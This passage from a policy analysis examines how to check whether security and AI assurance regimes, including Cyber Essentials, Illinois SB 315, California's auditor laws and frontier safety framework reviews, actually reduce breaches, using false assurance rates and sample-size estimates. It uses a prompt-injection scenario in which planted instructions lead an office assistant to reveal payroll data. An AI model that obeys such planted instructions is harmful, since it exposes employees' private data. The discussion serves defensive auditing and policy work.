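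| Limits on powerful accounts | Second-largest reduction in claims of eleven controls | Applies directly if the search component uses an account that can read every folder |
| Replacing unsupported software | 3.69 times more likely to claim without it | Applies to the old payroll server behind the assistant |
| Fast updates | Second most effective measure overall | Fixes flaws in the software, but not a model's tendency to follow planted instructions |
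| Logging and monitoring | Fourth-largest reduction in claims of eleven controls | Helps only if the logs include questions, retrieved files and answers |

Access control is the safest choice, because tight permissions limit what a tricked assistant can reveal even if nobody finds a reliable defence against prompt injection.

Fast updates carry over less well to AI systems. Woods and Seymour suggest that they work in ordinary IT partly because of shared public resources, including a catalogue of known vulnerabilities and a shorter list of those that attackers are using. An engineer can look up a flaw and install the fix. Lists of AI attacks exist too, but prompt injection usually has no fix to install. Fast updates can even do harm, as with LiteLLM, where the newest version was malicious.

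Frequent model updates would also make outcome statistics harder to interpret. The basic set of Cyber Essentials controls has stayed the same since 2014, so researchers can compare claims across years. An AI supplier can replace its model several times during the 12 months such a certificate lasts, so a comparison of certified and uncertified systems would average over several different products.

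Assessors also have no settled way of deciding whether an AI assistant resists planted instructions well enough. Two certifiers could therefore award the same certificate for quite different levels of protection, which would make any difference in breach rates between certified and uncertified organisations harder to detect.

Insurance claims and public breach reports would also miss many AI failures. If the assistant tells a sales representative what a colleague earns, that is a security failure, but the company probably won't claim on its insurance or appear in a breach database. Some attacks cause a loss without an intrusion. Woods and Seymour give the example of criminals using generated audio or video to impersonate a company's leaders. None of the controls in their review would prevent this, because the criminals don't need to enter the company's network.

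It is hard to predict which way an early comparison of certified and uncertified companies would be biased. Companies that volunteer for AI certification may have the best security teams, which would make the certificate look more effective than it is. They may also have connected AI to the most data and tools, which would give attackers more to reach and make the certificate look less effective. A first study would need to record how much AI each company uses and what its systems can access before anyone could attribute a difference in incidents to the certificate.

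## How to check an assurance regime against security outcomes

An assurance regime is a set of rules for checking and vouching for an organisation's security. Comparing breach rates is the most direct way to test whether a regime works, but also the slowest. Before enough breach data accumulates, regulators can learn a lot by checking whether certified organisations have the controls their certificates imply.

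### Checks from weakest to strongest

| Check | What the checker does | Main cost | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document review | Reads policies, registers and signed statements | A few days of an assessor's time | Anything the documents get wrong |
| Configuration evidence | Exports settings directly from live systems | Read access, and staff to arrange it | Systems nobody listed, and correct settings that fail under attack |
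| Unannounced independent testing | Attacks a control without warning the team that runs it | Skilled testers and some risk of disruption | Methods the tester did not try |
| Random re-audit | Has a different team test a random sample of certified firms | Many tests, and the legal right to demand them | Failures that the new team also overlooks |
| Matching certificates to incidents | Counts later incidents at certified and uncertified firms | A shared identifier and a duty to report | Unnoticed incidents, and differences between the firms that existed before certification |
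| Comparison across a legal threshold or start date | Compares firms that a law does and does not yet cover | Thousands of firms and several years | The effect on firms unlike those compared |

A buyer can assess one supplier through document review, configuration evidence and testing. The remaining checks show whether a whole scheme deserves trust. Only a regulator or certifying body can organise them, because a single buyer has no access to the other certified firms.

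Document review has some value. GovAssure reviewers worked from evidence that UK departments supplied and still found that the departments had overrated themselves. But a reviewer who only reads documents depends on the honesty and knowledge of the people who wrote them.

Configuration evidence is much better if the assessor collects it. A company that sends a screenshot can pick its best system and a time when the settings are right. An assessor with a read-only account can choose the system and the date, and export the permissions that the office assistant's search component is using at that moment.

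Advance notice weakens a test, because a company that knows the date can restrict access to the payroll folder the day before. A senior manager has to authorise an unannounced test, and the supplier may have to agree to it, but the people who run the assistant should not know about it. The test then also shows whether anyone notices the attack.

If the second team in a re-audit reads the same documents as the first, it will mostly repeat the first team's mistakes. The firms also have to be chosen at random, because firms that volunteer for a re-audit are probably better than average, and firms that somebody has complained about are probably worse.

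Researchers can match certificates to incidents only if each certificate identifies the organisation, the systems it covers and its start and end dates. Each incident report must identify the organisation in the same way and give the date and the system affected. If the report omits the system, researchers cannot tell a failure of a certified AI assistant from a stolen laptop in another department.

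Careful firms may seek certificates more often, and matching doesn't remove this selection bias. A law that decides who must be certified can help. Suppose, with invented numbers, that certification becomes compulsory in one region in 2028 and in another in 2030. Between 2027 and 2029, the yearly breach rate falls from 4.0% to 3.2% in the early region and from 4.2% to 3.9% in the late one. The late region's fall of 0.3 points is an estimate of how far the early region's rate would have fallen without compulsory certification, so the estimated effect of certification is the other 0.5 points. This assumes that both regions would otherwise have followed the same trend, which researchers can partly check by comparing their breach rates in earlier years.

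A size threshold allows a similar comparison. If a law covers firms with 250 or more employees, those with 240 and 260 are probably much alike, except that only the larger ones have to comply. The comparison fails if firms stay small to avoid the law, or if other rules start at the same size.

### The false assurance rate

The false assurance rate is the share of certified organisations that have a serious control failure. The scheme has to define "serious failure" beforehand as something a tester can verify, such as a sales account obtaining the planted payroll figure from the assistant.

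Suppose 1,000 firms apply for a certificate and 300 of them have a serious failure. The auditors catch 60% of these, so they reject 180 firms and pass 120. If they also pass all 700 sound firms, 820 firms get the certificate:

false assurance rate = 120 / (120 + 700) = 14.6%

About one certified firm in seven is therefore unsound, compared with three in ten applicants. The rate depends on the applicants as well as the auditors:

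| Applicants with a serious failure | Rate if auditors catch 60% | Rate if auditors catch 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.3% | 1.1% |
| 30% | 14.6% | 4.1% |
| 60% | 37.5% | 13.0% |

On this measure, mediocre auditors with good applicants (4.3%) score about the same as far better auditors with average applicants (4.1%). A scheme with a low rate may simply attract firms that were already secure, as Cyber Essentials probably does.

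Re-auditing a random sample of certified firms can estimate the share with serious security failures, even if none has been breached. If independent testers examine 100 firms and find a serious failure in 15, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 23%. That interval is wide, but it rules out the claim that nearly all certified firms are sound. Finding 60 failures among 400 firms would narrow it to about 12% to 19%. If each test took five working days, the 100 re-tests would occupy between two and three full-time testers for a year.

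If the scheme also publishes how many firms it rejected, outsiders can estimate what share of unsound applicants the auditors caught. If 9% to 23% of the 820 certified firms are unsound, that is roughly 75 to 190 firms. The auditors rejected 180, so they caught between 49% and 71% of the unsound applicants. This calculation only works if the rejected firms really were unsound, and certifiers have little reason to publish how many firms they reject.

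The re-testers will also miss some failures, so the measured rate is normally too low. If they find only 80% of failures, the 15 they report correspond to about 19 real ones.

A scheme can have a high false assurance rate and still protect people. If the 180 rejected firms fix their failures and pass at the second attempt, the scheme certifies all 1,000 firms, and 120 of them (12%) are unsound, down from 300. A buyer should still be wary of the certificate, but this audit has done more for security than one that rejected the same 180 firms and left them unchanged. To tell the two audits apart, researchers would need to know what happened to the rejected firms.

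### How many firms a breach study needs

Breaches are rare in any one year, so chance alone can produce a difference between two groups. Statisticians usually plan a study so that it has a 5% risk of reporting a difference when there is none and an 80% chance of detecting a real one. The number of firms needed in each group is then approximately

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

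where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the yearly breach rates. Telling 3% from 4% takes about 5,300 firms in each group, which would have about 159 and 212 breaches. Some other cases are as follows:

| Comparison | Firms needed in each group |
|---|---|
| Breach rates of 2% and 4% | 1,100 |
| Breach rates of 3% and 4% | 5,300 |
| The same, if firms report only half their breaches | 10,800 |
| Serious breaches only, at 0.3% and 0.4% | 55,000 |
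| Failures in a test of the control, at 15% and 30% | 120 |

These numbers assume that the groups are otherwise alike. Researchers who have to adjust for size, industry and use of AI will usually need more firms. Following the same firms for two years would roughly halve the number needed, though an AI system may change completely in that time.

Cyber Essentials has enough certificate holders for a study group of 5,300. A new AI certificate probably won't have that many holders for years, but researchers could easily find 120 firms to test. Tests of controls are therefore a realistic outcome measure for AI schemes in their first years, although a failed test is not a breach. Researchers could use larger, older schemes to find out how well test failures predict breaches.

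There are too few frontier developers for such a study. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) count 12 companies that had published a safety framework by May 2025 in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*. Somebody therefore has to examine incidents one by one. If the control that failed was in the scope of the last audit and the auditor passed it, the incident counts as false assurance. If the auditor had flagged it, the developer failed to act on a warning. If the control was outside the scope, the scope was too narrow. OpenAI's July incident would probably belong in the last group under any audit limited to its customer products, because the company had not applied those products' safeguards to the evaluation.

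### Illinois: an audit and a reporting duty

Illinois has the first US state law that requires independent audits of frontier developers. Governor Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026, according to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). The law applies to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its audit requirement applies to those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, including affiliates. From January 1, 2028, these large developers must have an outside auditor check every year whether they comply with their published framework. The framework must cover the protection of unreleased model weights, among other subjects.

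The developer hires the auditor. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) notes that the auditor must have suitable expertise and none of the conflicts of interest the law specifies. These rules exclude the most obviously compromised auditors, but an auditor who wants next year's contract still has a reason to please the developer. Illinois could remove that incentive without spending public money by choosing the auditors itself and paying them from a fee on large developers. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) points out that the state can already charge such a fee to cover the cost of running the law.

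The auditor has to describe whether the developer has "substantially complied", explain each deviation and assess the company's internal controls. The law entitles auditors to all necessary materials, so a good auditor could run tests, but one could plausibly write the required report from documents and interviews alone. Cooley believes that the law makes companies show that their processes operate as intended. How far that is true will depend on the standards auditors use.

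The law is stronger on incidents. Every frontier developer, large or small, must report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it occurred. The same two offices receive the audit reports, so they could match a developer's incidents to its latest audit. Smaller developers must report incidents but don't have to undergo audits, so in principle they could also serve as a comparison group. But there are very few developers in either group, and smaller ones have less reason to report because the civil penalties that Levi and colleagues describe fall on large developers.

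Outsiders will find it harder to match incidents to audits. Developers may redact what they consider necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, and DLA Piper finds no provision that gives any state body an explicit right to the full report. The official summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) says the law exempts some of the related information from freedom-of-information requests and requires the agency to prepare annual reports. If those reports resemble the "anonymized, and aggregated" yearly summary that a California Assembly analysis describes for that state's frontier law, readers will be able to count incidents but not connect them to an audit.

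Developers must keep the unredacted reports for as long as they deploy a frontier model and for five years after that, so a later law could open the reports to researchers or state investigators. For now, if an auditor passes a failing developer, no re-audit is planned that would reveal the mistake.

Illinois would also be hard to compare cleanly with other states. California and New York have similar transparency laws without an audit requirement, but the large developers sell the same models everywhere. A company audited for Illinois is therefore also audited for its customers in the other two states, which leaves no unaudited group for comparison.

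### California: rules for auditors

California regulates AI auditors, but neither of the two laws Governor Newsom signed on September 9, 2026, requires developers to undergo an audit. The California Assembly analysis describes amendments that would have added yearly third-party audits to the state's frontier law, starting in 2030 so that the number of AI auditors had time to grow, but the enacted law does not require audits.

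Under SB 813 (text in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, 2026), a state agency will designate "independent verification organizations" with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. The agency has until January 1, 2028 to write the criteria. A company may pay its verifier at market rates, but the payment cannot depend on the result. This prevents the crudest form of bias, though a verifier that fails too many clients could still lose business.

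Applicants have to tell the agency which benchmarks, metrics and methods they propose to use, so the agency could favour applicants whose methods test real systems. Once designated, organisations must report yearly to the agency and the legislature on their methods, funding and governance, but they don't have to report how many systems they assessed, how many failed, or what later happened to the ones that passed. With that information from each organisation, the agency could start to estimate false assurance rates.

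SB 813 gives companies one reason to volunteer for an audit. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, a completed audit under an identified standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case, so a court can still ask what the auditor tested. Ohio's law offers more protection, shielding businesses that implement a recognised framework.

The second law, AB 1405, sets up a public register of AI auditors. From January 1, 2029, anyone who audits AI controls needed to comply with California law must register first. The text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) prohibits auditors from evaluating their own work and from assigning anyone who held a relevant job at the client in the previous 12 months. An earlier version would also have stopped auditors from taking a job with the client for 12 months after an audit. The signed version only forbids them from seeking or accepting one during the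 audit.

AB 1405 is useful for re-audits because it requires auditors to keep the evidence behind their results for ten years and to state in the report what they could not assess. After a complaint, the agency can request the information it needs to investigate. If a rule like this had covered the audits in the Delve dispute, an investigator could have asked for the working papers. But the law probably does not cover ordinary SOC 2 reports for customers, because state law does not require them. Licensed accountants who follow their professional standards count as meeting the law's rules on independence and report content, and complaints about them go to the state's accountancy board.

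The audit report goes to the client, and the law does not require anyone to report incidents, but the law does give every registered auditor a number. If California added that number to the incident reports it already collects from frontier developers, it could see which auditors' clients report the most incidents. The comparison would have to adjust for client risk, or good auditors might start refusing riskier clients.

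### The 2025 proposal for reviews of safety frameworks

Homewood and colleagues propose voluntary reviews in which an outside body checks whether a frontier developer follows its own safety framework. Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 had already committed to such reviews. The proposal has more practical detail than the laws, including three ways to grade compliance.

A reviewer can grade each commitment as the developer wrote it, using grades such as compliant, partially compliant or noncompliant. This is cheap and easy to follow, but vague commitments leave a lot to the reviewer's judgement. The developer can also translate each commitment into specific controls, and the reviewer then tests a random selection of them. Homewood and colleagues give the example of keeping a model's safety case (the documented argument that the model is safe) accurate after release. They list five yes-or-no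 controls for this, including whether two named people monitor the safety case and whether the on-call engineer has an escalation protocol.

Controls are the easiest of these to check, but a control can exist and still fail. OpenAI's on-call staff looked at the June 27 alert and let the evaluation continue. A reviewer who only confirmed that an escalation protocol existed would have missed that problem, but might have found it by triggering a false alert.

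The remaining option is a maturity scale, on which the reviewer rates each process from "reactive" to "optimized". The usual target is the third of five levels, which means staff have fully defined the process and follow it consistently. The scale suits processes that are hard to reduce to yes or no, such as forecasting when a model will reach a dangerous capability. But a poor process could also reach the third level if staff define it fully and follow it consistently.

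Reviews also vary widely in the evidence they use, which Homewood and colleagues sort into four tiers. Structural evidence, such as organisation charts and board minutes, shows how a company means to govern itself. Procedural evidence documents its processes, operational evidence shows what staff do in practice, and technical evidence includes system logs and the reviewer's own tests. In the "minimalist" version of the proposal, a large accounting firm would look only at structural evidence, and the developer would then announce the review. In the "comprehensive" version, experts would join the accountants, use all four tiers every year and publish a summary. A developer could truthfully claim an independent review under either version, so a customer learns very little from that claim alone.

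The developer pays in either case. Homewood and colleagues acknowledge that auditors may be too generous because they want to keep large clients, and that small audit firms may feel this pressure most because one client can provide much of their income. They suggest choosing a reviewer that sells the company no other services. They also expect audit firms to care about their reputations. Reputation would be a stronger safeguard if somebody published false assurance rates, because an auditor's mistakes would then be visible.

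The proposal deliberately leaves out what Homewood and colleagues call an adequacy review, which would assess whether the framework itself is good enough. A developer could therefore pass a compliance review even if its framework ignored the area where the next incident will happen. An incident match would expose this gap, but the proposal's disclosure options cover only the review's findings.

### The new accountants' certificate

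The Illinois law doesn't cover companies that use an AI assistant but don't build frontier models, so they will mostly see voluntary certificates. In October, the AICPA, which sets the rules for SOC 2 reports, announced such a certificate with the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). The two organizations describe it as the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risk of AI systems and agents.

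The AICPA's involvement will make the certificate familiar to buyers who already ask for SOC 2 reports. But "business risk" is broader than security, so a product could do well overall despite weak access controls. Buyers should ask who chose and paid the tester, whether the tester attacked the live product, and which version of the model the results cover. No certificate announced in October could have a record of outcomes by December 2026.

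AIUC's name refers to underwriting, the business of deciding which risks to insure and at what price. If it insures certificate holders, it will see their claims and lose money when unsound firms are certified. That would give it a better reason to test strictly than an auditor has when the fee is the same whether or not a firm is sound. It would also have the data to estimate false assurance, and if it published the number of holders, claims and re-test failures each year, others could check its record.

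### How the regimes compare

| Regime | Who pays the auditor | Are systems tested? | Can incidents be matched to audits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | The developer | Possible, but the law centres on compliance and internal controls | By the state, for a very small number of developers |
| California SB 813 | The company under assessment, if it volunteers | Depends on the methods the agency accepts | No, because verifiers don't report results |
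| California AB 1405 | Normally the client | Depends on industry standards | No, but auditors' evidence survives for ten years |
| 2025 review proposal | The developer | Only in the more demanding versions | No |

None of them includes a random re-audit of organisations that have already passed, which is probably the cheapest improvement available. Besides fees, reliance on free model access can threaten independence, because an investigator without its own computing budget has to accept the tools on offer. *California is deciding who may verify AI*, a news item republished by the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney, reports that METR's unpaid investigation of OpenAI relied on free access to a model from the same family that took part in the July attack.

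European rules are similarly mixed. Cooley compares Illinois with two EU laws. The Digital Services Act requires independent audits of very large online platforms, and the AI Act requires providers of certain high-risk systems to pass a conformity assessment and keep monitoring the product after sale. Providers could use that monitoring to link an assessment to later failures if they recorded both for the same version. According to Homewood and colleagues, the third draft of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models recommended in 2025 that companies assess for themselves whether they will follow their frameworks.

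### Objections to outcome checks

Companies reasonably worry that test results will help attackers, since reviewers see security systems and their weaknesses. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020, although most of those third parties were presumably not auditors. Companies can reduce this risk by logging which files a reviewer opens, splitting duties among reviewers and keeping sensitive papers in a supervised room.

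The public doesn't need details of the vulnerabilities. A regulator can publish, for example, that 15 of 100 certified firms failed without naming the firms or describing their vulnerabilities, and can wait to publish until the firms have fixed them. Illinois could let developers redact vulnerabilities but require them to disclose the audit's scope, dates and methods, and the number of controls that failed.

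Companies may also prepare for the test instead of improving their security. Levi and colleagues suggest that developers consider a trial audit before the law requires a real one, and Homewood and colleagues recommend an internal review first. If a trial reveals an open payroll folder and the company closes it, the preparation has made employees' data safer. Preparation becomes a problem when a company adjusts its system to the particular test, for example by having the assistant block the planted figure and nothing else.

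Testers can detect whether firms are tuning their systems to the tests by keeping some tests secret. If firms pass 95% of the published tests but only 70% of comparable secret ones, the gap shows how much of the score comes from tuning. Testers would need to replace the secret tests regularly, because details can leak through conversation and through suppliers that serve many firms.

Incomplete incident reports are a harder problem because they can reverse a result. Suppose 3% of certified firms have a breach each year and 80% of those firms notice it, while 4% of uncertified firms have a breach and only half notice. If firms report every breach they notice, the reported rates are 2.4% for certified firms and 2.0% for uncertified firms, so the safer group looks worse. A stricter reporting duty would not help much, because firms can't report breaches they haven't noticed.

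Unannounced tests can partly correct the reported rates. If testers break into a sample of firms in both groups and record how often someone notices, they obtain the detection rates of 80% and 50%. Dividing the reported rates by these gives back 3% and 4%. This assumes that real attackers are as easy to notice as testers, but skilled attackers who want to stay hidden are probably harder to notice. Researchers can also count events that don't depend on the victim's attention, such as stolen data appearing for sale.

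Insurers know which customers claimed, how much the breach cost and often which controls the customer had. Some would say this is better data than any regulator could collect. The 92% figure for Cyber Essentials comes from this kind of source. But insurers only see firms that buy insurance and losses worth claiming for. They also compete on pricing risk, so they have little reason to share their data.

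Insurers could support a first check by sharing just four numbers for each band of company size: how many certified and uncertified customers they have, and how many claims came from each group. An insurer could give these numbers to a statistics office without naming anyone, and readers could then calculate the uncertainty. For AI certificates, the insurer would also need to record which customers use AI agents and what those agents can reach.
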